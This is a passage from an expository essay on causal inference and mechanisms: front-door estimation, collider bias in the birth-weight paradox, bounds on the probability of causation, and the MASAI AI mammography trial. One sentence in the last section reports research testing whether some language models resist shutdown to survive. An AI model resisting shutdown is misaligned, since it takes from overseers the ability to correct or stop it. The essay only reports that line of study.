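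Researchers therefore need to know a good deal about the mechanism before they can use the mediator. Pearl wrote in 1993 that they have to "penetrate a stable mechanism" that is fairly isolated from everything else, and he thought such mechanisms might be scarce in social and economic life. The front-door method requires more knowledge of the mechanism than the Russo–Williamson thesis does, because researchers must know that no route from cause to effect bypasses the mediator, as well as that some mechanism exists. But the method requires less knowledge of the effect. Researchers don't need to know beforehand that smoking affects cancer, because the formula gives zero if either step turns out to have no effect.

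### Applications

Economists have been reluctant to use the method because suitable mediators are so hard to find. Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler think they found one in ride-hailing. They wanted to know whether agreeing to share an Uber or Lyft ride makes passengers tip less, and they used data on rides in Chicago in the summer of 2019 (Bellemare 2020). Shared rides are cheaper, so people who agree to share may be more careful with money, which would confound a direct comparison.

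However, a passenger who agrees to share may still ride alone if nobody nearby is going the same way. Bellemare and colleagues used actual sharing as the mediator. They compared trips in the same two-hour period with the same full fare, origin and destination, and argued that the remaining differences in who got matched were unrelated to generosity. If sharing itself reduced tips, passengers who got a match should tip less than those who agreed to share but rode alone. They found that most of the gap in tips was due to the kind of passenger who agrees to share. Nobody shares without agreeing to, so the data lack one of the four combinations of agreeing and sharing, and the estimate applies only to passengers who agreed.

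This is a good use of the method because the researchers had an independent reason to trust the assumption about the mediator. They knew roughly how the companies match passengers, and a matching algorithm has no obvious way to respond to how much a passenger will tip.

*The Paper of How* (Bellemare and Bloem, 2020), an earlier version of the same work, checked the method against a randomised trial with rice farmers in Mali. Some farmers received free fertiliser and others received none. Those who received it were randomly given either the full recommended amount or half. The amount received was the mediator.

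| Outcome | Effect in the trial | Front-door estimate, ignoring treatment in the second step | Front-door estimate, conditioning on treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of farmers using fertiliser | 0.639 | 0.603 | 0.009 |
| Quantity of fertiliser used | 27.24 | 26.64 | 17.58 |

The figures in the third column are close to the trial's, but they are weak support for the method because Bellemare and Bloem left out the step that deals with confounding. They could do so only because the trial had randomised the treatment, which made the front-door method unnecessary. The last column shows the results with that step included. No farmer in the control group received fertiliser, so the fourth assumption failed and the comparison had to be between farmers who got half the amount and farmers who got all of it. Presumably both groups were about equally likely to use some, which is why the estimated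 effect on use almost vanished.

Bellemare and colleagues also describe two applications by Glynn and Kashin, one on job training and earnings and the other on early voting and turnout. Both produced results close to those of existing experiments. Glynn and Kashin acknowledged that the method's assumptions do not hold for job-training programmes, and they used a modified version of the method for early voting.

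A front-door estimate can still be useful when the method's assumptions are slightly wrong. In a simulation by Bellemare and Bloem where all the assumptions held, the true effect was 0.250. The front-door method gave 0.254 and a simple regression gave 0.454. They then let the confounder affect the mediator. While this influence was weak, the front-door estimate was biased, but less than the regression's. It became as biased as the regression's once a unit of the confounder moved the mediator about twice as far as a unit of the treatment did, and more biased beyond that. In another simulation, the treatment worked through two separate mediators and the true effect was 0.500. With only one mediator measured, the front-door method gave 0.246, which was further from the truth than the simple regression's 0.703.

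### Finding an effect without a mediator

In many graphs, researchers can calculate an effect without measuring any mediator. Kincaid uses this to argue against the view that mediators are essential to causal inference.

Randomisation is the simplest case. If a lottery decides who smokes, the raw difference in cancer rates between smokers and non-smokers is the effect of smoking. Nobody would run such a trial with cigarettes, but medical researchers routinely run them with drugs.

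Adjustment works if researchers can measure the confounders. Pearl's "back-door criterion" requires that the variables they adjust for block every back-door path from cause to effect, and that none of them be a consequence of the cause. If researchers could test for the gene in the first story above, they would compare smokers and non-smokers with the same genotype and find the risk 4.5 points lower among smokers, without knowing anything about tar. Adjusting for tar as well would wrongly remove this difference.

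An instrument can help estimate an effect when the confounder is unmeasured. An instrument is a variable that affects the cause, affects the outcome only through the cause, and shares no confounder with the outcome. Pearl's example is the price of cigarettes. Suppose a price rise cuts the share of people who smoke by 10 percentage points and the cancer rate by 1 percentage point. If smoking has the same effect on everybody, it must raise each person's risk by 1/10, or 10 percentage points. If the effect varies between people, an instrument generally gives only upper and lower limits for the average effect.

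These methods support Kincaid's claim that one can do without a mediator, but outside a randomised trial they still require knowledge of how things work. To use the price of cigarettes, a researcher has to know that it doesn't affect cancer except through smoking, for example by leaving smokers with less money for food. As with the front-door method, this is mostly knowledge that certain causal routes are absent. It need not include evidence about how smoke produces a tumour, so it is not the evidence that defenders of the Russo–Williamson thesis usually have in mind.

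Researchers can also check an estimate from an instrument against one from a mediator. Pearl points out that the two methods rely on almost entirely different assumptions. If cigarette prices (the instrument) and tar deposits (the mediator) led to the same estimate, a critic would have to explain why two unrelated errors agreed.

### Why a chain is easier to refute than an arrow

Kincaid denies that mediators are necessary, but he thinks they can strengthen a causal claim because a critic who blames a confounder then has more correlations to explain. He thinks a more detailed theory faces a tougher test.

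The logic of causal graphs makes the test exact. Suppose the theory is only that training causes employment, with a single arrow between them. This is compatible with any correlation whatever, and so is the rival theory that a hidden trait causes both. Now suppose the theory is that training causes skill and skill causes employment, with no other route and no confounder. In this chain, training and employment must be independent among people with the same level of skill:

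P(employment | training, skill) = P(employment | skill)

In the earlier example, training affected employment only through skill, so the same share of skilled people, 70 per cent, found work whether or not they had trained.

A hidden trait would usually break this pattern. Suppose half of all job-seekers have a trait that gives them a 90 per cent chance each of being trained, being skilled and having a job. For everyone else, each chance is 10 per cent. Nothing else links the three. All three then correlate strongly, and 82 per cent of trained people have jobs, against 18 per cent of untrained people. But among skilled people, 89 per cent of the trained have jobs, against 50 per cent of the untrained, because training is still a clue to the hidden trait even when we know that someone is skilled. The chain implies no gap among skilled people, so these data would count decisively against the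 chain.

If real data passed the test, the critic would need a very particular kind of confounder. Skill could itself be the common cause, because people who are already skilled are keener to train and also find work more easily. This would imply the same independence as the chain, but researchers could rule it out by measuring skill before training starts. Otherwise, the confounder's influence would have to cancel out exactly, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

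Failing the test is harder to interpret. Training may also provide useful contacts, or researchers may have measured skill badly. In either case, training and employment would still be correlated among people with the same skill score, even though training does raise employment.

Pearl's invented data fail the test. Among people with tar, 85 per cent of smokers have cancer against 5 per cent of non-smokers, so a simple chain from smoking through tar to cancer cannot fully explain the data. Adding the genotype as an unmeasured confounder of smoking and cancer explains the gap, but it also removes the only independence that the data could have contradicted. The graph can then fit any figures for smoking, tar and cancer.

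## Smoking in pregnancy, where adjusting for a mediator misleads

In Pearl's example, tar helps because the front-door formula uses it to estimate each step from smoking to cancer separately. Comparing outcomes while holding a mediator fixed is much riskier. When epidemiologists did this with birth weight, smoking during pregnancy seemed to protect some babies.

### The birth-weight paradox

In the United States in 1991, babies of smokers were more likely than babies of non-smokers to have a low birth weight (under 2,500 grams) and to die in infancy. But among low-weight babies, those of smokers died 0.79 times as often as those of non-smokers.

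The epidemiologist Jacob Yerushalmy had found the same pattern decades earlier. According to *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* (2017), he found that smokers' babies did better at low birth weights but worse above about 3,000 grams, and worse overall. *Resolutions of the birthweight paradox* (VanderWeele, 2014) notes that several later studies replicated the result. *Collider and reporting biases involved in the analyses of cause of death* (2023) recounts that some people took the pattern as a reason to doubt that smoking in pregnancy was harmful.

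Similar reversals appear when researchers compare twins with single babies, older mothers with younger ones, or women who have high blood pressure with women who don't. The explanation is therefore unlikely to be specific to tobacco.

The 2023 paper credits Hernández-Díaz and colleagues with showing that the structure of the causal graph could explain the paradox. In the graph, an arrow runs from smoking to birth weight, because smoking makes babies smaller. Other causes of low birth weight, such as birth defects or malnutrition, have arrows to both birth weight and death. There may also be an arrow from birth weight to death, if being small is itself dangerous, and one directly from smoking to death, if smoking does harm in other ways.

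Birth weight can be a mediator between smoking and infant death. It is also a collider, because smoking and birth defects both affect it. Comparing only babies of similar weight can cause a different error for each role.

### Removing part of a real effect

Suppose first that smoking kills babies only by making them small, and that nothing else affects both weight and survival. These invented figures are for 10,000 babies of smokers and 10,000 of non-smokers:

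| | Smokers' babies | Deaths | Non-smokers' babies | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low weight | 1,200 | 120 (10%) | 600 | 60 (10%) |
| Normal weight | 8,800 | 88 (1%) | 9,400 | 94 (1%) |
| All | 10,000 | 208 (2.08%) | 10,000 | 154 (1.54%) |

Smoking causes 54 extra deaths, but within each weight group, the babies of smokers and non-smokers die at the same rate. A researcher who adjusted for birth weight would find no effect, because smoking does harm only through birth weight and the adjustment removes that harm from the estimate. If smoking also harmed babies in other ways, the adjustment would remove only the part of the effect that occurs through weight.

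The adjusted figure correctly measures smoking's effect on survival by routes other than birth weight, which in this example is zero. The mistake is to conclude from it that smoking doesn't kill babies.

### Creating an association that is not causal

Now suppose that smoking still makes babies smaller, but neither smoking nor low weight affects survival. Two per cent of babies in each group have a serious birth defect, which always makes them small and kills a quarter of them.

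| | Smokers' babies | Deaths | Non-smokers' babies | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low weight, birth defect | 200 | 50 (25%) | 200 | 50 (25%) |
| Low weight, no defect | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 400 | 4 (1%) |
| All low weight | 1,200 | 60 (5%) | 600 | 54 (9%) |
| Normal weight | 8,800 | 88 (1%) | 9,400 | 94 (1%) |
| All | 10,000 | 148 (1.48%) | 10,000 | 148 (1.48%) |

Overall, smokers' and non-smokers' babies die at the same rate. But among low-weight babies, 5 per cent of smokers' babies die, compared with 9 per cent of non-smokers'. When a non-smoker's baby is small, the cause must be something other than smoking, and may well be a birth defect. A third of non-smokers' small babies have a birth defect, compared with a sixth of smokers'. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* (Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt, 2017) quotes VanderWeele, who calls comparing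 the two groups' low-weight babies "an unfair comparison".

The same thing can happen when smoking does harm. Suppose it multiplies every baby's risk of death by 1.5. The overall death rate among smokers' babies rises to 2.22 per cent, compared with 1.48 per cent for the others. Among babies of normal weight, the rates are 1.5 per cent for smokers' babies and 1 per cent for the others. But among small babies they are 7.5 per cent and 9 per cent, so smokers' small babies still appear to do better, which is the pattern Yerushalmy found.

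A doctor could reasonably use the comparison of small babies for prediction, since a small baby whose mother smoked has better prospects here than one whose mother didn't. But the comparison doesn't show what would happen if the mother stopped smoking. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, write that such estimates do not reflect a causal relationship in any population, including the one that produced them. Adjusting for a collider is therefore worse than adjusting for a pure mediator, which at least answers a different causal question.

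To estimate only the effect of smoking that bypasses birth weight, researchers therefore have to hold weight fixed and also measure whatever affects both weight and survival. In the example, comparing babies with the same weight and defect status would correctly show that smoking multiplies the risk by 1.5. *Maternal smoking behaviour during pregnancy* (2026), a study of about 16.5 million American births, treats birth weight as a mediator between smoking and sudden unexpected infant death, and divides the effect into direct and indirect parts. That division could have the same problem if an unmeasured condition makes babies both smaller and more likely to die.

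### Whether this explains the real data

The invented figures show that a collider could produce the paradox, but not that it did. The hidden cause, here a birth defect, must also have a strong effect. In the version where smoking multiplies the risk by 1.5, smokers' small babies do better only if the defect raises the risk of death more than sevenfold, and the example assumes a 25-fold increase.

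*Collider Bias Is Only a Partial Explanation for the Obesity Paradox* (2016) raises this objection about a similar puzzle. Among patients with some diseases, such as diabetes, obese people die less often than others. The paper argues that a collider can reverse an important effect only if the hidden cause is so powerful that researchers would be unlikely to miss it. Obesity also seems protective in the general population, where people aren't selected by disease. The objection is weaker for birth weight, because serious birth defects are an obvious candidate for such a cause.

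Loh and Ananth (2025), in *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?*, tested this kind of explanation on a related case. Pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure, often leads to early delivery. Among babies born early, those whose mothers had pre-eclampsia die less often than those whose mothers did not. Loh and Ananth used records of 203,990 American births from 2002 to 2008, about 12,000 of them with pre-eclampsia. They estimated that pre-eclampsia multiplied the risk of stillbirth or death in the first month by 1.56 overall, but by 0.60 through routes other than early delivery. Taken at face value, the second estimate would mean that pre-eclampsia protects babies, apart from its effect of causing early delivery.

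Loh and Ananth then took account of three complications that can affect both early delivery and survival: separation of the placenta, poor growth and infection of the membranes around the baby. Treating these complications as confounders moved the estimate only from 0.60 to 0.64, and treating them as further mediators moved it to 0.53. They suspect that none of the three was a strong enough confounder to matter much, and calculate that an unmeasured one would have to affect survival strongly to remove the apparent protection. Birth defects, which they list as a possible unmeasured confounder, could be that strong. Until someone includes such causes in the analysis, the collider explanation of this case is plausible but not established.

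Other explanations are possible. Studies usually leave out pregnancies that end before 20 weeks, so they may miss the babies whom pre-eclampsia harms most. Some researchers have suggested that the mother's stress matures the baby's lungs early, though others dispute this.

Another approach divides deaths by the number of pregnancies still under way instead of the number of births. Suppose that 10,000 women with pre-eclampsia and 10,000 without it are still pregnant at 32 weeks. That week, 200 of the first group give birth and 6 of the babies die, while 50 of the second group give birth and 3 of the babies die. The death rate per birth is 3 per cent with pre-eclampsia and 6 per cent without, but the rate per pregnancy still under way is twice as high with pre-eclampsia. *Towards a unified perinatal theory* (2019) reports that counting all fetuses at risk in this way eliminates the paradox,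 and that advocates of this approach regard the rates per birth as useful for prediction but not for causal conclusions. They agree with the researchers who blame a collider that comparing only the babies born early is a poor way to find out what pre-eclampsia does.

### Kincaid's argument about regression

Kincaid argues that adding possible mechanisms to a regression can damage a causal inference. Social scientists routinely add control variables when they regress an outcome on a suspected cause, hoping to remove confounding. His example is the large literature on economic growth, in which economists collect data on national income and many other variables for most countries and look for what makes economies grow.

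Kincaid doesn't work through a particular growth regression, but an example shows how one could go wrong. Suppose an economist wants to know whether secure property rights increase growth. If they do so by encouraging investment, controlling for investment will hide some or all of the effect. A country's credit rating may depend on both its property rights and its growth, so controlling for the rating can create an association between them even if neither affects the other. Colonial history might be a confounder, in which case the economist should control for it. All three would look like sensible controls to someone who knew only that they correlate with growth.

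Kincaid treats mediators and colliders as separate kinds of control variable, but birth weight can be both. The collider he describes is a common effect of the cause and the outcome, whereas birth weight is a common effect of the cause and something else that affects the outcome. His warning applies to both cases, but the problem is easier to miss with birth weight, because the researcher may correctly recognise it as a mediator and not check whether it is also a collider.

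Conditioning on an effect of a collider creates a spurious correlation, though Kincaid mistakenly says that conditioning on a cause of one does. The second table can illustrate the difference, with birth weight as the collider. Suppose hospitals admit 90 per cent of low-weight babies and 10 per cent of the rest to intensive care. Among the admitted babies, 3.2 per cent of smokers' babies die, against 3.9 per cent of the others, even though smoking has no effect on survival in this example. The gap appears because admission depends on weight, so selecting admitted babies partly selects small ones. The mother's height is a cause of birth weight. If it has no connection with smoking or birth defects, comparing babies whose mothers are equally tall creates no such gap.

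Controlling for a collider can bias the estimated size of an effect downwards, although Kincaid states in a footnote that it biases the estimate upwards. Adjusting for birth weight made smoking look protective among small babies, and in the earlier example, training that had no effect seemed to reduce the chances of work among members of the trade association.

### Knowing which variables to leave alone

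Researchers can avoid some of these errors by not adjusting for anything that happens after the supposed cause. To find the total effect of smoking on survival, they should leave out birth weight and adjust for earlier confounders, which might include poverty.

But timing alone is not enough, as another of Kincaid's footnotes implies. Suppose that stress makes women more likely both to smoke and to see a doctor before they become pregnant, and that an inherited illness makes them more likely both to see a doctor and to lose a baby. Seeing a doctor is then a collider, so controlling for it introduces bias, even though it comes before the pregnancy and affects neither smoking nor the baby. Among women who saw a doctor, those who weren't under stress are more likely to have the illness. They are also less likely to smoke, so smoking will look safer than it is.

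Researchers therefore need to know much about what causes what before they choose their controls. Daniel and colleagues stress that this information has to come from knowledge of the subject and of how the study was done, because it is not in the data. Researchers can use a causal graph only to make the information explicit and work out its consequences. Even Kincaid's minimum, knowing which variables are not part of the mechanism, is knowledge about mechanisms, though much less than an account of how smoking harms a fetus.

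The epidemiologists Nancy Krieger and George Davey Smith rejected the graph's explanation of the birth-weight paradox and preferred a biological one. They suggested that some babies are small because of random genetic accidents around conception, which do far more harm than smoking. Daniel and colleagues replied that this is nearly the same explanation, since the graph requires only that some such cause exists, and Krieger and Davey Smith describe one in more detail. The two explanations are compatible, but the biological one has a practical advantage, because researchers who know what the hidden cause is can try to measure it and check whether the paradox disappears.

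Adjusting for birth weight causes the error here, as adjusting for skill did in the job-training example. The mechanistic finding that smoking makes babies smaller is not at fault, and it supports the claim that smoking harms them if small size is itself dangerous. Researchers were misled only when they compared smokers' and nonsmokers' babies of the same weight and treated the difference as an effect of smoking.

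## One exposed patient, and how much an observed intermediate step proves

Researchers who study smoking in pregnancy ask what smoking does to babies in general, but a court may have to decide whether one drug harmed one patient, and a historian may ask whether inequality led to democracy in one country. Observing an intermediate step usually proves much less about a single case than about a whole population, where measuring tar could help researchers calculate an effect. In a single case, it is better at ruling out a cause than at showing that the cause was responsible.

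### The probability of causation

Murtas, Dawid and Musio (2017), in *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, discuss Ann, who took a drug and died. The probability of causation is the probability that she would have lived without the drug, given that she took it and died. In general, for an exposure X and an outcome Y:

PC = P(Y would not have happened without X | X and Y both happened)

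Even a perfect trial usually gives only a range for this probability. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2022), in *Bounding Causes of Effects With Mediators*, imagine a trial in which a medicine raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. The medicine might make healthy the two thirds of children who would otherwise be ill, and make the remaining third ill. Every healthy child who took it would then owe their health to it, so the probability of causation would be 1. Or it might cure one third of the children and do nothing for the rest. Half of the healthy children who took it would then have been healthy anyway, so the probability would be 0.5. Both possibilities produce the same trial results, and a larger trial wouldn't distinguish them, because nobody can observe the same child both with and without the medicine.

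### A worked example

Suppose a drug (X) can damage the liver (Y) through a toxic breakdown product (M), which some other medicines also produce. Assume that researchers know these invented figures exactly:

- P(M | X) = 0.9 and P(M | not X) = 0.3
- P(Y | M) = 0.6 and P(Y | not M) = 0.1

Assume also that the drug affects the liver only through the product, which makes M a complete mediator, that there is no confounding, and that how a person responds at the first step is independent of how they respond at the second. The overall rates of liver damage are then:

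P(Y | X) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55

P(Y | not X) = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25

A patient took the drug and has liver damage. If we know only that 55 per cent of people have liver damage with the drug and 25 per cent without it, we know that the drug raises the risk by 30 points on balance. It may also protect some people, but at most the 25 per cent who would have liver damage without it. For each person it protects, it must harm one more to produce the same net increase, so it harms between 30 and 55 per cent of people. The probability that it caused this patient's damage is therefore between 0.30 / 0.55, or about 0.55, and 0.55 / 0.55, or 1.

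Now suppose we also know the rates for each step, but nobody has tested this patient for the product. The same reasoning applies to each step:

- The drug raises the share of people with the product by 60 points. It can prevent the product in at most 10 per cent, because only 10 per cent of people who take the drug lack it. So it causes the product in 60 to 70 per cent.
- The product raises the risk of liver damage by 50 points. It can prevent damage in at most 10 per cent, because only 10 per cent of people without the product have damage. So it causes damage in 50 to 60 per cent.

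The drug can cause liver damage either by causing the product, which then causes the damage, or by preventing the product in someone whom the product would have protected. The share of people the drug harms is therefore at least 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30, and at most 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.43. Dividing these bounds by 0.55 gives a range of about 0.55 to 0.78.

The upper limit falls because a probability of 1 would require the drug to protect 25 per cent of people, but with these two steps it can protect at most 13 per cent. The lower limit doesn't change, because the drug may still protect nobody.

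Finally, suppose a blood test finds the product in this patient. Among people who took the drug and have the product, the probability that the drug caused the product is between 0.6 / 0.9 and 0.7 / 0.9, or 0.67 to 0.78. Among people with the product and liver damage, the probability that the product caused the damage is between 0.5 / 0.6 and 0.6 / 0.6, or 0.83 to 1. The drug caused the damage only if both links held, so we multiply the two ranges and get a probability of 0.56 to 0.78 that it did.

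| What we know about the patient and the process | Lowest PC | Highest PC |
|---|---|---|
| Drug and liver damage only | 0.545 | 1 |
| The rates for each step as well, no blood test | 0.545 | 0.782 |
| Blood test finds the product | 0.556 | 0.778 |
| Blood test finds no product | 0 | 1 |
| No product, and the drug never prevents it | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the narrowing came from knowing how the process works in the population. The positive blood test was predictable and so added very little, since 54 of every 55 people who take the drug and have liver damage have the product. Knowing the process also did not raise the minimum probability that the drug was to blame. The trial had already put that minimum at 0.545, which is enough for a claimant who must show that the drug was more likely than not to blame.

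A negative test can settle whether the drug caused the damage, but only with further knowledge. If the product is absent, the drug can have caused the damage only by preventing a product that would have protected this patient. The rates alone don't exclude this. They are consistent with the drug having prevented the product in every treated person who lacks it, or in none of them, so the probability that the drug caused the damage could be anywhere from 0 to 1. But if pharmacologists know that the drug never prevents the product, it can't have caused the damage.

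Knowing that the drug never prevents the product also weakens the case against the drug when the test is positive. The drug must then cause the product in exactly 60 per cent of people, instead of up to 70, and the upper limit falls from 0.78 to 0.67.

### Why more steps cannot prove the cause

Dawid and colleagues show that observing more intermediate steps does little to confirm that the cause produced the outcome, even when researchers know the rates for every step and find that every step occurred. In the example of the schoolchildren, they divide the medicine's effect into an unlimited number of similar small steps, all of them observed, and the lower limit rises only from 0.5 to 0.58.

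With five identical steps, for example, each must raise the chance of the next by about 80 percentage points to produce the medicine's overall effect, since 0.8⁵ is about one third. The probability that a given step caused the next is then at least 0.89. But all five links must hold, and 0.89⁵ is about 0.56. Adding steps makes each link more certain, but it also means more links must hold.

Some chains give a higher lower limit, but none can raise it above P(not Y | not X), the share of unexposed people who don't have the outcome. For the liver drug this is 0.75. A chain reaches this limit if the product occurs only in people who take the drug and always damages the liver. To keep the same overall rates, 40 per cent of people who take the drug must then have the product, and 25 per cent of those without it must have liver damage. If a patient has the product, it must have come from the drug.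 But a quarter of people would have had liver damage without the drug, and we can't tell from the product whether this patient is one of them.

So no number of positive mediators can prove that the drug was responsible, unless liver damage never occurs without the drug, in which case the trial would already have proved it. If more than half of unexposed people have the outcome, no evidence about mediators can guarantee that the exposure was more likely than not the cause, which is the standard of proof in some civil cases.

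Dawid and colleagues describe this asymmetry with two terms from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. In a "hoop test", we look for evidence we expect to find if a hypothesis is true, so its absence counts heavily against the hypothesis. In a "smoking-gun test", we look for evidence that is unlikely to turn up but would be very convincing if it did. In their analysis, a mediator can provide a hoop test but not a smoking-gun test.

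These results assume a simple chain. Researchers can test that assumption as they would test the chain from training through skill to work, but passing the test doesn't prove it true. If frail people are more likely both to form the product because of the drug and to suffer damage because of the product, the two steps aren't independent, and we can't simply multiply their probabilities.

It also matters that the cause has no other route to the outcome. *Qualitative Inference from Causal Models* (Humphreys and Jacobs, 2017) repeats a standard philosophical example in which a boulder rolls towards you, you duck, and you survive. The boulder caused you to duck, and ducking saved your life. But the boulder also threatened your life directly, so ducking is not a complete mediator, and someone who confirmed both links would wrongly conclude that the boulder saved your life.

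### Other evidence can do more

Facts about the patient from before the exposure can prove that the drug caused the damage, which mediators cannot do. Suppose 75 per cent of people have a gene that fully protects them from liver damage unless they take the drug, and everyone else gets liver damage without it. This fits the 25 per cent rate among people who don't take the drug. If our patient has the gene, the drug must have caused the damage. Dawid and colleagues use a similarly extreme case only to show that certainty is possible.

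Murtas and colleagues point out that observations from outside an experiment can also narrow the range. Suppose half of all people choose to take the drug, and half of those who don't take it have liver damage. The people with liver damage who didn't take the drug then make up 25 per cent of the population, which is the whole share who would have liver damage if nobody took it. So none of the people who choose to take the drug would have had liver damage without it. If one of them does have liver damage, the drug caused it, and we can know this from statistics alone, without any evidence about the intermediate steps.

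Such extreme figures are rare, and researchers usually still get a range. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) reports a general formula for the narrowest range that experimental and observational data allow, including when the exposure and outcome have more than two possible values. *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (2026) adds information about mediators in this more general setting and derives new upper limits. In the liver example, too, knowing the process lowered only the upper limit.

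### Which clues are worth looking for

Social scientists who investigate single cases often use process tracing. *Process Tracing with Causal Models* defines it as drawing causal inferences about one case from data on that case. The data may concern intermediate steps, the background, or what happened afterwards.

Humphreys and Jacobs use causal graphs to decide which of these data are worth collecting. Their graphs include unobserved factors that determine how a particular case responds to its causes. For the liver patient, one such factor has an arrow into the product and determines whether the drug would cause the product, prevent it or make no difference to it. Another has an arrow into liver damage and determines how the liver would respond to the product. Asking whether the drug caused the damage means asking about these two factors together.

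A new clue about a single case can be informative only if what we already know leaves open a path in the graph between the clue and at least one of these factors. Researchers estimating effects in a population, by contrast, want to block the paths that create misleading correlations.

Suppose we know that the patient took the drug and has liver damage. The blood test for the product satisfies the rule because one of the unobserved factors has an arrow directly into the product. Jaundice doesn't satisfy the rule if it depends only on liver damage, because every path from jaundice to the unobserved factors then runs through the damage. Since we already know about the damage, observing jaundice adds no information about its cause. If we didn't yet know about the damage, jaundice would be a useful clue.

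Some later symptoms are informative even when we already know about the liver damage. Suppose an inherited trait makes the liver vulnerable to the product and also causes a rash in people with liver damage. The rash is then evidence that the patient has the trait.

The rule excludes useless clues, but the ones that remain can also be useless. If everyone who takes the drug has the product, for instance, testing a patient who took it adds nothing. Otherwise, how much we learn depends on what we already believed about each step. *Process Tracing with Causal Models* works through a chain in which, at each step, the probability is 0.4 that the effect is positive, 0.2 that it is negative, 0.2 that the outcome always occurs and 0.2 that it never occurs. When the cause and the final outcome have both occurred, the probability that one caused the other is 0.39. Finding that the intermediate step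 occurred raises this to 0.44, and finding that it didn't lowers it to 0.25. If all four possibilities were equally probable at each step, the probability would be 0.25 whether or not the intermediate step occurred.

These are single figures instead of ranges because the researcher has assumed how common each kind of response is, which usually can't be determined from population rates. With strong enough assumptions, even a positive mediator can be decisive. Humphreys and Jacobs give three conditions: there are no cases where the intermediate step would occur with or without the cause, there are none where the outcome would occur with or without the step, and at least one of the two links never works in reverse. This is consistent with Dawid and colleagues' result that mediators cannot provide a smoking gun, because they use only what can be learned from population rates. But an investigator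 who claims to have found a smoking gun has to explain how they know that this patient's liver would have been healthy without the product, and finding the product in the patient's blood cannot show that.

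## Breast screening and shutdown tests, where behaviour settles a claim about AI

Researchers can run one AI model thousands of times and change a single detail of its instructions, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Behavioural evidence, which comes only from a system's inputs and outputs, can therefore support some causal claims about AI very well. Researchers have used it to test whether AI support improves breast-cancer screening, and whether some language models resist being shut down because they want to survive. In both cases they learned a good deal about what the systems do, but it is harder to tell from behaviour alone whether a model wants anything.

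### The MASAI trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI system could reduce radiologists' workload without missing cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. After each woman's mammogram, a computer assigned her at random to standard or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a neural network scored the mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the system marked suspicious areas on the riskier images, but the radiologists still decided whom to recall for further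 tests.

The trial randomised 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022. The detection and workload figures below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the interval-cancer rates in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
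|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

AI support raised detection by 29 per cent and cut the number of readings by 44 per cent, with no significant increase in false positives. These differences are far too large to be due to chance, and randomisation controls for confounders.

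Interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The trial aimed to show that AI support did not increase them by more than 20 per cent. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly met this aim. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases". If the true reduction is the 12 per cent observed, a trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

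Gommers and colleagues also found that screening with AI had a higher sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening catches. Screening caught 338 of 420 cancers (80.5 per cent) with AI and 262 of 355 (73.8 per cent) without it. Most of this gain comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Standard screening would presumably have found some of the extra cancers at the next round. Others might never have harmed the patient, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. This worry applies mainly to in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Screening found 68 of these with AI and 45 without. It also found more invasive cancers with AI, 270 against 217, so needless detection probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

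The trial therefore established that this way of using AI finds more cancers with less work in the setting where it was tried. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer. These conclusions can be reached without knowing how the network recognises a tumour, and that knowledge would not have made the uncertain conclusions more certain.

The researchers did have some evidence about the steps between AI support and detection. Lång and colleagues report that in the first 40,000 women screened with AI, the 7 per cent whose mammograms scored 10 accounted for 85 per cent of the cancers found. The second reading could have inflated that share, but earlier studies of stored mammograms gave a similar figure. This evidence, which came entirely from the network's outputs, is mechanistic in Illari's sense because it concerns how AI support leads to detection, by directing radiologists' attention to the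 right images.

### What an explanation would add

Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, compare medical AI with two treatments. James Lind's trial gave good evidence that lemons cure scurvy, but nobody could explain why the juice stopped working after boiling or contact with copper, or why limes worked less well. These failures kept the remedy in dispute until chemists identified vitamin C. Lithium still has no agreed mechanism. Doctors prescribe it for bipolar disorder because trials support its use, but they can't tell whether each proposed mechanism produces the benefit or only a side effect.

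In both examples, the explanation matters most after a trial has shown that the treatment works, because it helps people improve the treatment and predict where it will fail. The same is true of breast screening. Lång and colleagues suggest that AI may be oversensitive to calcifications, small deposits that are a typical sign of in situ cancer. Knowing which image features led to which detections might help researchers reduce needless diagnoses without losing the useful ones.

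An explanation could also show that a system might fail in a new hospital. Boge and Mosig describe a system that seemed to recognise pneumonia on X-rays but had partly learned to recognise images from an emergency-room machine, whose patients were more likely to have pneumonia. This clue helped on the original data but would be useless in hospitals without that machine. MASAI used one reading centre, one type of mammography machine, one version of one AI system, and mostly experienced radiologists, so a hospital that differs in these respects can't assume it would get the same result.

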